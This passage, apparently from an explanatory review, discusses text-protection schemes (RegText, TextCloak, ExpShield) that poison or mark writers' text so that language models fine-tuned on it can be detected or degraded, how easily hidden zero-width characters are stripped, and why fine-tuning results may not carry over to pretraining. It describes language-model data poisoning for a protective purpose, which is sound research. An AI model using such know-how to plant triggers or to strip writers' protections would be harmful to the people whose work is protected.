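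The weakness of this method is that the hidden material can be removed. Deleting zero-width characters takes a single pass over the text and much less computation than training a model on it, although Liu and colleagues argue that checking hundreds of billions of tokens would take substantial resources and that four common extraction tools leave the hidden material in place. Words hidden by formatting are harder to remove after extraction because they look like any other words. Continued training on new clean text did not bring the memorized texts back, and the attacks became less accurate as this training continued.

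### Pretraining from scratch

Scraped web text is used for both pretraining and fine-tuning, and many people who want to protect their writing worry mainly about pretraining. None of the experiments with RegText, TextCloak or ExpShield tested pretraining on protected text. All three teams took models already pretrained on large collections of clean text and fine-tuned them on protected data.

The fine-tuning results may not carry over to pretraining, where the poisons could work better or worse. A model trained from scratch has no earlier knowledge to fall back on, which made image classifiers much easier to poison. But pretraining has no class labels or fixed answers for a mark to predict, and one person's writing would be a tiny share of the data. ExpShield comes closest to this setting because its models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, as in pretraining. But its largest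 language model had 7 billion parameters and was already pretrained before it was trained on any protected pages.
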